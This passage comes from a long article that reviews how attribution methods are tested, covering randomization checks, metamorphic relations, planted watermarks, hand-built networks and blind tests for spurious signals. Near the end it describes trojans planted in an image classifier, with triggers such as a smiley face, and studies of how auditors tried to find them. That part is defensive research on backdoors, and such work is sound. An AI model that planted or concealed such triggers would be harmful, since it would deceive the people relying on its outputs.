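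Comparing classes in this way leaves the network intact, so the objections to half-random networks don't apply. But the comparison needs signed scores. If a retina network outputs a probability p for "male" and 1 − p for "female", the gradient map for one sex is the map for the other with the signs reversed. Without the signs the two maps are identical, and a correct method would appear to fail.

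PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which did well at finding the signal in simulated images with suppressors, also ignored the later layers here. Sixt and colleagues note that converging on the direction of the signal might be desirable for PatternNet. This would help someone locate information in the data, but not learn what a particular network does with it.

Guided backpropagation can ignore the last layers and still pass Yona and Greenfeld's tests, because the trained and random networks in those tests also differ in the early layers. So if the output has changed and the similarity measure is sound, failing a test counts against using a method for a specific purpose, such as explaining why the network chose one class over another.

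### Repairing the randomization test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of removing the advantage of noisy maps. One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. This made gradient methods look worse and narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between methods, though only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

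Efficient MPRT measures the relative rise in a map's entropy after the whole network is randomized, instead of comparing maps pixel by pixel. To compute the entropy, it sorts the map's scores into bins and takes −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. Entropy is low when most scores fall into one bin. For example, a map with 90% of its scores in one bin and 10% in another has an entropy of 0.325. If randomizing the network splits the scores evenly between the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.693, and the result is (0.693 − 0.325) / 0.325 = 1.13.

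The noise program would score about 0, since its maps are equally irregular before and after randomization. In the experiments, random attributions ranked lower than under the original test, but they weren't always last. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, reversing the earlier order. Every method changed at least somewhat under randomization, so Hedström and colleagues count them all as passing the yes-or-no version.

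They also scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1 by checking whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. At least one revised test scored higher than the original in all sixteen settings, though often by less than the margin of error, and no score exceeded 0.74.

Efficient MPRT assumes that a random network's map should be more irregular than a trained network's, which correctness doesn't require. A faithful map of a signal spread over thousands of pixels may already look like noise, and it would score poorly on the test.

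Researchers still use the original test, with changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder's group. LIME can return a completely flat map for a random network whose output no longer depends on the image regions. That map is correct, and the paper counts it as having no similarity to the original map.

### Metamorphic testing

Software testers have long had to test programs without knowing the right output. For example, nobody can list every page a search engine should return, but adding a restriction to a search should never produce more results. Metamorphic testing checks relations like this between different runs of a program.

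Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied it to attributions. A Rashomon set is a group of models that are about equally accurate but may rely on different features. The researchers trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and another 85 to predict the quality of red wines, then kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. That left 16 models for houses and 27 for wines, all based on decision trees. They computed SHAP and LIME scores, shifted features by a fixed amount, and recorded how often each of five relations failed:

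| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wines, SHAP | Wines, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
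| Shifting features with scores near zero has no real effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of shifting the top two features are in the same ratio as their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The scores contain some information about the models. Across all features, the rank correlation between scores and effects averaged 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the house data, and about 0.3 for both on the wine data, compared with 0 for random scores. Spieker and colleagues caution that a violation does not necessarily mean the attribution method failed.

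Several of the relations can fail even when every score is right. For example, with the model x₁ + 2x₂, the input (10, 1) and a baseline of zero, the features contribute 10 and 2. Raising each feature by 1 changes the output by 1 and 2, so the feature with the higher score has the smaller effect, and the ratio of effects is ½, while the ratio of scores is 5. The two differ because the test measures the effect of a small change rather than how the features produced this output, which is what the scores describe. For the same reason, a feature that equals its baseline can have a score of zero and still affect the output when shifted.

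The relations between models rest on even stronger assumptions. Let model A be 2x₁ + x₂ and model B be 3x₁ + 4x₂, both at the input (1, 1). With a zero baseline, A's top feature is x₁ and B's is x₂, but B is more sensitive to x₁ than A is, so the relation fails even though both attributions are exact. The paper describes its score for this relation as comparing two features within each model, which would avoid this problem but not the one with small changes. Two models could also respond to a shared top feature in opposite directions even if both attributions were correct.

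Spieker and colleagues suspect that many differences between SHAP explanations of equally accurate models come from SHAP rather than from the models. The high failure rates for different top features are only weak evidence for this, since they come from the 10 to 12% of comparisons in which the top features differed. With LIME, all 27 wine models had the same top feature for every wine tested. That feature may really dominate, or LIME may be failing to show differences between the models, and the study doesn't establish which. Shifting one chemical measurement while keeping the related ones unchanged can also create off-distribution inputs.

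Checks that follow from a method's own definition avoid these disputes. For example, integrated gradients scores must add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. If they don't, the program has a bug or has approximated the average slope too roughly. But a program that divided the correct total among the pixels at random would also pass this check.

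## Planted signals with a known answer

None of the tests so far required anyone to know the correct attribution. Testers can also create a case where they do know it, by planting a signal in the training data and arranging the task so that a network has to use it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The tester adds a signal to a known region of the input, and the label determines which inputs get it.
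2. The rest of the input can predict the label only up to a certain accuracy.
3. A trained network predicts the labels of new inputs more accurately than that.
4. The network must therefore be using the region with the signal.
5. A correct attribution gives high scores to what the network uses, so it has to highlight that region.

An attribution that gives the region low scores is mistaken, and nobody needs any intuition about the task to see it.

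### One watermark, then two

Suppose a hospital has X-rays labelled "cancer" or "no cancer". Adding a watermark to every cancer image would not force a network to use the watermark, because the network could learn to recognise tumours instead. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* solves this by reassigning the labels, keeping each one with probability r and flipping it otherwise. With r = 0.8, a network that recognises tumours perfectly but ignores the watermark matches the new labels 80% of the time. With r = 0.5, it matches them only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

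The tester now adds a watermark to every image whose new label is "cancer" and trains a network, which gets 95% of new images right. The X-rays themselves can't predict the new labels, so the network is almost certainly using the watermark. Even on a test of only 20 images, a network that ignored the watermark would get 19 or more right about once in 50,000 tries.

In an image without a watermark, the empty corner means "no cancer", so a correct map should highlight that corner too. If the tester puts one watermark at the top for one class and another at the bottom for the other, scores in either place are acceptable, since a network could identify both classes by checking only the top. Earlier benchmarks often accepted only the mark for the image's own class, so correct attributions may have been counted as wrong.

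The fifth step does not specify how much of the total score the region should get. With r = 0.5, the researchers expect nearly all of it, because features outside the region cannot predict the label on their own. But those features could still help a network detect the signal. For example, one of the planted signals is a slight dimming of the centre of a photograph, which a network might detect by comparing the centre with the edges. The edges would then be a suppressor variable, and a faithful map would highlight them.

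If the same images also had a second watermark in the opposite corner, a network could reach 95% accuracy by using either mark or both, so its accuracy would no longer show which it uses. A map that highlights only the top left corner might be right, or it might miss a second mark that the network also relies on. The tester could still object to scores outside both corners, but could not judge how the map divides the score between them.

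In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one for each class. Each image had a large object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and both objects differed between the classes. The network learned to classify the two images correctly. When the researchers showed it the objects separately, it classified both edge objects correctly but scored only 50% on the central ones. This shows that a network can ignore a signal that predicts the class, but two training images are too few to show how often that happens.

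The same problem has affected published benchmarks. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues built one that always showed dogs on one kind of background and birds on another, and they treated the background as the correct answer. The researchers who reassigned the labels found that a network trained on those images could reach high accuracy from either the background or the animal alone.

### Results for maps, attention and selected words

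The researchers reassigned the labels at r = 0.5 and trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species. Each network's photographs contained one of five planted signals: a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noisy pixels or a watermark. For the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured the share of each map's scores, ignoring signs, that fell inside the planted region.

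SHAP, the best of the five methods, put 69% of its scores in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A map of random scores would have an average of 40% in those regions. The other 31% of SHAP's scores went to pixels that could not predict the label by themselves.

SHAP's performance depended on the signal. It gave watermarks a larger share of the attribution as their font size increased and as the network became more accurate during training. Other combinations of method and signal showed weak or inconsistent trends. This is a poor result for anyone searching for hidden signals, since people can find obvious ones without help. Methods also tended to detect a watermark better than its absence. The researchers suspect that the network detects watermarks and outputs "negative" by default when it finds none.

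For values of r above 0.5, the original image becomes useful too, and the correct division of credit depends on a definition. The researchers used Shapley values for accuracy. Take r = 0.7 and a network that is always right:

- The original image alone gives at most 70% accuracy. It therefore adds at most 20 percentage points to the 50% expected by guessing, and nothing once the watermark is available. The average is at most 10.
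- The watermark alone adds 50 points, and it adds at least 30 if the image is already available. The average is at least 40.

The watermark should therefore get at least 80% of the credit. The share SHAP gave to watermarks declined as r rose, and plain gradients stayed in the predicted range for images that contained the watermark, but the other signals showed no such pattern. Failing this check is weaker evidence against a method, because the check depends on using Shapley values for accuracy to define a correct map, and nobody has to accept that definition.

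The researchers repeated the test on 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network exceeded 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words. They received 8.6% of the attention in the first run and an average of 10.3% over eleven runs.

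In a second version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. One trained network concentrated its attention on exactly those articles, but in ten further training runs, attention on them averaged only 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. A tester who had stopped after the first network would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The network mixes information from neighbouring words before it assigns attention, so the information in an article can reach the output through another word, which may explain part of the failure.

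Rationale models, which select some of the words and then classify the review from those words alone, did better. In the simple version of the test, nearly all of them selected articles almost perfectly. When only half of the articles were informative, however, the models sometimes selected useless articles and left out useful ones, especially if they were trained by reinforcement learning. The classifier can use only the words in the rationale, but it may not use all of them.

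### Comparing two networks

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, and made 1,000 images of each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The same dog should therefore get higher scores in an attribution map of the object network than in one of the scene network. This comparison doesn't require deciding exactly how high a region's score should be.

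Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, roughly chance, while the scene network improved slightly. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite effect. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* argues that these altered images are off-distribution, so a network's failure on them does not prove that it ignored what was left. But the comparison requires only the weaker claim that objects matter more to one network than to the other.

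Grad-CAM's attribution maps differed more between the two networks than any other method's. Yang and Kim then trained ten scene networks and varied how many of the ten scene classes contained a dog. When only bamboo forests contained a dog, removing it reduced accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes did, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed the decline in the dog's importance, whereas guided backpropagation kept outlining the dog.

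Another of their tests is less convincing. They adjusted a dog-like patch until adding it barely changed the network's outputs, and expected the average attribution score in that area to change by no more than 10%. Most methods exceeded this limit on over 80% of images. But features, and their correct scores, can change a lot without changing the output. The model 3x₁ − 2x₂ outputs 4 at both (2, 1) and (4, 4), yet with a zero baseline the correct scores go from 6 and −2 to 12 and −8.

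### A network with weights set by hand

In all of these benchmarks, testers have to infer what a network learned from its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by choosing every weight themselves. Their main network takes a picture with patches of several colours on a dark background and outputs which patch colour covers the most pixels.

Ordinary network units can check whether a pixel has an exact colour. A few of them can output 1 if a whole number is greater than 4 and 0 otherwise, and a few more can do the same for 5. Subtracting the second output from the first gives 1 for exactly 5 and 0 for every other whole number. A colour consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network checks each one, adds the three results and subtracts 2, which leaves 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers count the matching pixels. The finished network has 17 layers and about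 675,000 weights.

Because the network only counts, every pixel in a patch matters equally. Pixels of a given colour raise the probability of that answer, pixels of the other patch colours lower it, and the background has no effect. Zhang and colleagues compared attributions with this answer using the F1 score, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with how fully it covers them. They set 0.5 as the pass mark:

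- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when the researchers ignored signs and failed when they counted positive or negative scores separately.
- LIME's result depended on the program that divided the picture into regions for it. It passed with SAM, a modern segmentation network, and failed with an older algorithm called Felzenszwalb.
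- Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the background colour, which has a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. It failed with the usual black baseline, although the two shades look almost the same.
- Grad-CAM passed on pixels that raised the output, when the researchers blurred the correct answer to suit its coarse maps.

The result for integrated gradients may not be an error. With a black baseline, the method explains why the network's output for the picture differs from its output for a black image. Zhang and colleagues designed their network to react unpredictably to colours it was not built for, as trained networks may do. If the network reacts this way to black, replacing the background with black changes the output, so the background belongs in the explanation. The benchmark's correct answer therefore assumes a particular baseline, and a retinal photograph has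 no built-in baseline.

The researchers also used the hand-set network to check removal tests. They ranked attribution methods by their agreement with the correct answer and then by each removal test. In a version of the network without the unpredictable reactions to off-distribution inputs, the correlation with the correct ranking was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. With those reactions, the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47. Off-distribution inputs can therefore distort removal tests badly, although insertion was a mediocre guide even without those reactions.

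Setting the weights by hand makes the network unusual in other ways. The number detector's output has a sharp peak exactly at its target number, so it has no well-defined slope there, and gradient methods must use whatever value the software substitutes. This would rarely happen in a trained network. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a method's failure only to refute the claim that it works on every network of a given type. They also acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one and that they did not study transformers.

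### Birds with removable parts

Another way to find out what a trained network uses is to change the object in the picture. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Software can redraw the same bird without its beak, showing whatever was behind the beak. The resulting fall in the network's output is the beak's true importance for that picture, and the tester compares it with the total attribution inside the beak.

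The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is in-distribution. Hesse and colleagues label each incomplete bird with every species that fits its remaining parts. The correct answer comes from the network's own outputs, so this benchmark, unlike a planted watermark, needs no assumption about what the network learned.

The known answer is still the effect of removing one part at a time. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a simplified model in which each part works separately. The test therefore favours occlusion, which would get a perfect score if it removed the parts in the same way.

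Methods that share credit among interacting parts are at a disadvantage. There are 2,592 possible combinations of parts and only 50 species, so a few parts may be enough to identify a bird. Suppose one species can be identified by its beak and tail alone, or by its wings and feet alone. Removing any single part leaves one of these pairs intact, so a perfectly trained network stays certain of its answer. The true importance of every part is therefore zero, while Shapley values would divide the credit among all four. A user who wants to know which parts the prediction is based on would find the Shapley values more helpful.

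Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable species. For time series, they traced each silhouette and recorded the distance from its centre to each point on the outline. To remove a wing, they deleted it from the picture and traced the outline again. For tables, they trained a network on three numerical features and defined a feature's importance as how much the output fell when they lowered that feature by one small step.

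They tested nine methods, though not every method on every kind of data. In these results, a similarity of 1 means that an attribution matches the correct answer perfectly:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | not tested | 0.636 |
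| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| T-SHAP (regions) | not tested | 0.386 | not tested |
| T-SHAP (windows) | not tested | 0.424 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.784 |

KernelSHAP is a sampling version of SHAP, T-SHAP is a version for time series, and LORE derives its scores from decision rules. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP's result on time series may have been near zero partly because it treated each point in time as a separate feature, and because they gave it a small set of reference examples to save computing time.

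The plain gradient's success on tables says little about its quality in general, because the effect of one small step is almost the same thing as the slope. The labels in that task depend on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

Suppose a network computes the sum itself, and that x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. The first feature contributes 0.5 and the second about 0.18. Because the sine curve is flat at its top, lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces the sum by only 0.00006, while lowering x₂ by 0.01 reduces it by 0.0028. Under the benchmark, x₂ would count as about 45 times as important as x₁, even though the sum could not reach 0.6 if x₁ were zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would score worse for giving these contributions correctly.

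On the silhouettes, the ranking of methods depended on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity but came first, with 0.932, on a measure of how well scores separate relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones. The plain gradient got 0.500 on that measure, which is chance level. LIME receives the picture already divided into regions, which helps it separate the bird from the background, but it did not reliably find the parts that mattered. The differences in similarity were also small compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.4 for the leading methods.

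A benchmark can favour a method even more directly when its ground truth has been checked against that method's output. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) describes synthetic images with a defined importance for every pixel, and the researchers verified these values by comparing them with LIME's output. A good result for LIME on such a benchmark is therefore not independent evidence in its favour.

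### Time series and prompts

The software package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) makes it easier to plant signals in time series. It generates a background series, adds a distinctive pattern to part of it and records where the pattern is. In one example, both classes have a noisy background, but one contains a single bump and the other a burst of oscillation. Each pattern takes up 30% of the series and is placed at random. The package measures how much of an attribution falls where the pattern is.

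The package does not reassign labels, because the background is the same noise for both classes and should not predict the class. Baer warns that this assumption can fail if the procedure creates other differences between the classes. Rescaling could do this. If software adjusts every series to have an average of zero after adding the pattern, a bump pushes the rest of its series down, while an oscillation leaves the rest about where it was. A network could then use the background to tell the classes apart, and a faithful attribution would fail the test. A tester can check for this by training a second network on the series with the windows cut out. If that network beats chance, the second step of the argument is false.

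Testers can also plant something that should not matter. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant sentences, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar, into prompts for models that write or summarise computer code. They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same, and checked that their attribution method, FeatureSHAP, gave the inserted sentence a score close to zero, where the scores for each prompt add up to 1.

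Across four models and two tasks, FeatureSHAP gave an inserted nonsense sentence an average score between 0.010 and 0.049, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random scores. In a harder version, where the inserted text came from another programming prompt, its averages were between 0.009 and 0.035. The researchers also asked GPT-5-mini to guess the scores from the prompt and the output, and its averages were between 0.014 and 0.031. FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of eight comparisons, but the gaps were small. GPT-5-mini had no access to the model it was explaining, so a method can do well on this test by judging what looks relevant, which is plausibility rather than faithfulness.

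A score above zero is not always a mistake either. FeatureSHAP removes many combinations of sentences and compares the resulting outputs. An inserted sentence that doesn't change the full prompt's output may matter a great deal once the real instructions are missing, and Shapley values are meant to include that effect. Low scores for irrelevant text are therefore not necessary for a correct Shapley attribution, although Vitale and colleagues describe them as necessary but not sufficient for a correct attribution.

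### From planted signals to unknown ones

Success at finding planted watermarks is weak evidence that an attribution method would find the features that let a network surpass human experts. Planted signals are usually local, simple and chosen by people, whereas those features may be tiny differences in brightness across a whole retinal photograph, or combinations of measurements that are each uninformative alone.

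The usual measures cannot test for a signal that is spread across the whole image. If a tester adds a faint pattern to every pixel, the planted region is the whole image, so any map, even random noise, puts 100% of its scores in the right place. The tester could make the pattern stronger in some areas and check whether those areas score higher, but, as with the two watermarks, a trained network may not rely most on the strongest areas. With a hand-set network, the tester would know the correct scores, but the network would be less like the ones people want to explain.

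Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on their images does not guarantee correct attributions for real ones, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Their argument is reasonable when the easy test resembles the real task, but a method could miss a dimmed patch of sky and still be good at finding a pattern of blood vessels. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* recommends that before explaining the real network, developers train similar networks that have to use known features and try the planned attribution methods on them. A team studying retinas could do this with its own photographs and network design, without knowing how male and female retinas differ. The paper also suggests using generative models to plant features that are more realistic than watermarks.

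Rankings of attribution methods should at least carry over from one planted signal to another if they are to carry over to unknown features. Much of the evidence here suggests that they don't. SHAP tracked watermarks better than other signals, and the plain gradient had a similarity of 0.980 on tables but 0.378 on silhouettes.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, though for tests of attribution methods rather than the methods themselves. They placed circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books and treated the shape's pixels as the correct attribution. Networks reached about 99% accuracy on these pictures. The researchers then compared how well different tests agreed with the correct answers on these pictures and on FunnyBirds. The removal test ROAD and a new measure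 that includes it agreed well on both datasets. Average Drop, which multiplies the image by its attribution map and measures how much the network's confidence falls, agreed least on both.

Both datasets show compact objects against a background, so this agreement has been shown only between similar kinds of images. The correct answer for the shapes is also uncertain, because a network can recognise a square by its corners. A map that faithfully highlighted only the corners would score lower for leaving out the rest of the square.

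Testing the rankings on real networks would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could rank five attribution methods on planted signals, publish the ranking, and then run experiments to establish what several real networks depend on, for example by photographing the same eyes at different exposures. If the planted tests were uninformative, the top-ranked method would come first on a given real network about one time in five, and on all three of three unrelated networks less than 1% of the time. Success would support using the ranking on similar tasks. But researchers can run these experiments only on features that someone has identified and can change, so the evidence would still not cover features that people cannot describe.

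## Finding a signal nobody suspected

A tester who has planted a watermark in the corner of an image knows where on the attribution map to look, and records a success if 30% of the score falls there. Someone who has never heard of the watermark may look at the same map and notice only the other 70%. The tester only has to check whether one known feature was used, while the other person has to pick the watermark out from everything else on the map and realise that it doesn't belong there.

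A blind test measures whether people can use attributions to discover a signal they didn't suspect. One person plants a signal and trains a network that relies on it. A second person, who doesn't know what signal to expect, receives the network and its attributions and has to decide whether something is wrong. The first person can grade that decision because they know what they planted.

Planting a stripe in photographs of dogs imitates only part of the problem. Users may not expect the stripe, but when they see it highlighted, they know it has nothing to do with breed. If a signal were planted in a retinal photograph, they might not know whether it was relevant.

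### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions can reveal a spurious signal that nobody suspected. They noted that earlier successes with attributions mostly involved signals that researchers already knew or suspected. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They gave one class in each dataset one of three spurious signals: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

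To check that a network relied on the signal, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the signal's class. They called a network spurious if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

They then compared attribution maps using SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity measure from the randomization tests. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one, and anything above 0.75 a strong one. The table gives the results for hand X-rays with two of the four attribution methods they tested:

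| Maps compared | Tag, plain gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, plain gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: spurious network on marked images, against an ideal map of the signal alone (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern: spurious against normal network, both on unmarked images (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
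| False alarm: normal against spurious network, both on marked images (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

With the tag, a user who knows to add it to an image and inspect that spot can confirm that the network uses it. With the blur, the maps barely resembled the ideal even on blurred images, so the methods failed at confirmation too. (An appendix table that appears to report the same comparison for blurred hands gives 0.49 to 0.92, so this failure is less certain than the main figures suggest.)

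The cause-for-concern measure simulates the situation of a user who doesn't know the signal and has only ordinary images. If the spurious network's maps look like a normal network's, nothing will alert the user. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods did not reveal unknown tags or stripes. The evidence is clearest for guided backpropagation, which had a similarity score of 0.75. The plain gradient scored 0.37, a weak resemblance by their own rule, so its maps did differ from the normal network's. But two normal networks trained separately would also have different maps, and a user who sees only one network has nothing to compare it with.

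A faithful attribution can fail this test when an image has no tag, because a correct map may have nothing unusual to highlight. The fault is then in the choice of images rather than the attribution method, but someone who doesn't suspect a tag has no reason to choose other images.

The researchers also report that attributions highlight signals a network does not use. They compared normal networks' attribution maps for tagged images with the ideal map, which highlights only the tag, and the similarity always exceeded 0.4. For dogs, the plain gradient's similarity was slightly higher when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71).

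This is hard to interpret because SSIM gives two blank patches a perfect score. The ideal map is blank everywhere except on the tag, so any mostly blank map will score well, even if it misses the tag. The false alarms are easier to believe for guided backpropagation, which tends to outline whatever is in the picture.

Adebayo and colleagues then gave dog-breed networks to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

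| Shown with the predictions | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Spurious network, not warned | Spurious network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Attribution maps lowered the rating of spurious networks from 4 to 3, even among people who had no warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who hesitate may still deploy the network. The only group to reject spurious networks had both a warning and concept scores. These scores measure how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user has chosen to test, so they can reveal a stripe only if someone thinks to test for one.

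### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied within the year with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, which put a trained classifier in the user's place. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on attribution maps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on maps from the remaining 60. It saw one map at a time and had to tell which kind of network the map came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

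The signals were a small square, a stripe, and faint noise over the whole image. The images came from two collections of computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. With integrated gradients as the attribution method, the classifier got these results:

| Signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unmarked images of other classes | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unmarked images of other classes |
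|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.799 | 0.590 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Noise | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

The surprising results came from unmarked images of other classes, which contain no signal and whose classes never had one in training. People could see nothing odd in these images' maps, but the classifier was almost always right on 3dshapes. The cause-for-concern measure gave those networks' maps a similarity above 0.8, which would not normally count as a warning.

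Cardozo and colleagues also tested the older measures on maps they made up. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where a perfect map scores 1. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images score below 0.001, so the result evidently depends heavily on how one applies SSIM. Under the new score, noise gets about 0.51, which makes it easy to see that the maps are useless.

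This is good evidence that the maps contained information about the networks' training. It is weaker evidence that attributions can reveal an unsuspected signal, because the classifier was trained on 140 networks labelled as relying on the signal or not, and the test used the same signal. An auditor with a single network would have no such labelled examples to train a classifier on.

The classifier also may not have learned anything about where the signal was. Cardozo and colleagues constructed ideal maps that highlighted the stripe, or its usual place, only when a network was relying on it. With those maps, the classifier scored 0.492 on unmarked images of other classes, which is chance. It did better with the real maps, so they must have carried some side effect of training on marked images. An auditor could tell from such a side effect that a network is unusual without being able to work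 out why.

One could test this by training the classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, then testing it on networks that rely on noise. If it still beat chance by a wide margin, it could be used to flag networks that rely on signals nobody has thought of. Without that experiment, the two studies are compatible, because people did not find the signals but a program that had seen many examples could tell the networks apart.

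### Twelve hidden triggers

A trojan is a rule hidden in a network that makes it give a wrong answer, chosen by whoever planted the rule, in response to a particular trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that made the network label anything as a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as a jellybean texture applied to the whole photograph. Four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which the network learned to label as a cicada. The pasted pictures and styles worked 82 to 100% of the time, and the objects 31 to 43%.

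The researchers tested 16 attribution methods, using only the pasted pictures. They gave each method 100 images that already contained a trigger and measured how well its map correlated with the trigger's outline, so the test was not blind. They ran the test on the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat an edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and a few others were slightly better than the edge detector on average, and most of the rest tended to do worse.

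The correlation is a strict measure, because a map that marks only the smiley's eyes would score poorly but might still help a person find the smiley. Casper and colleagues add that their benchmark doesn't establish whether a tool is valuable. Trojans may be easier to find than natural faults, because planting one tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the model's answer.

Their broader criticism is that attributions may add little to an engineer's search for faults. An attribution can only describe an input that somebody already has. If no available photograph contains a fork labelled as a cicada, no attribution map will reveal the rule. If one does, an engineer could find the problem by looking at the network's mistakes, perhaps just as easily. In the only cases they know of where attributions helped find faults, the attributions guided small changes to a text until a language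 model failed.

The criticism is strongest where people can see what the mistakes have in common. Misclassified retinal photographs may look no different from any others, so a map that narrows the search to one area could save work that inspecting the images would not, provided the map is correct.

For the blind part of the study, Casper and colleagues used feature synthesis, which builds images from scratch that make the model give a chosen answer, so it needs no example of the trigger. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. People picked correctly 47% of the time with the best single tool and 49% with all nine tools together. No tool reliably helped people identify triggers that were styles.

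The network also contained four secret triggers, which entrants in a contest tried to identify. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that two of five entries identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One entry trained an image generator to produce patches that fooled the network. The other searched a long list of words for concepts that affected this network but not an ordinary one. Neither used feature attributions. Every trigger was an object with a name, which gave both entries an advantage that an auditor of retinal networks would lack.

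### Newer searches

These studies used small networks and designs from 2014 and 2015. Later work has revisited several of their questions, starting with whether a map can show a signal that is absent from the image.

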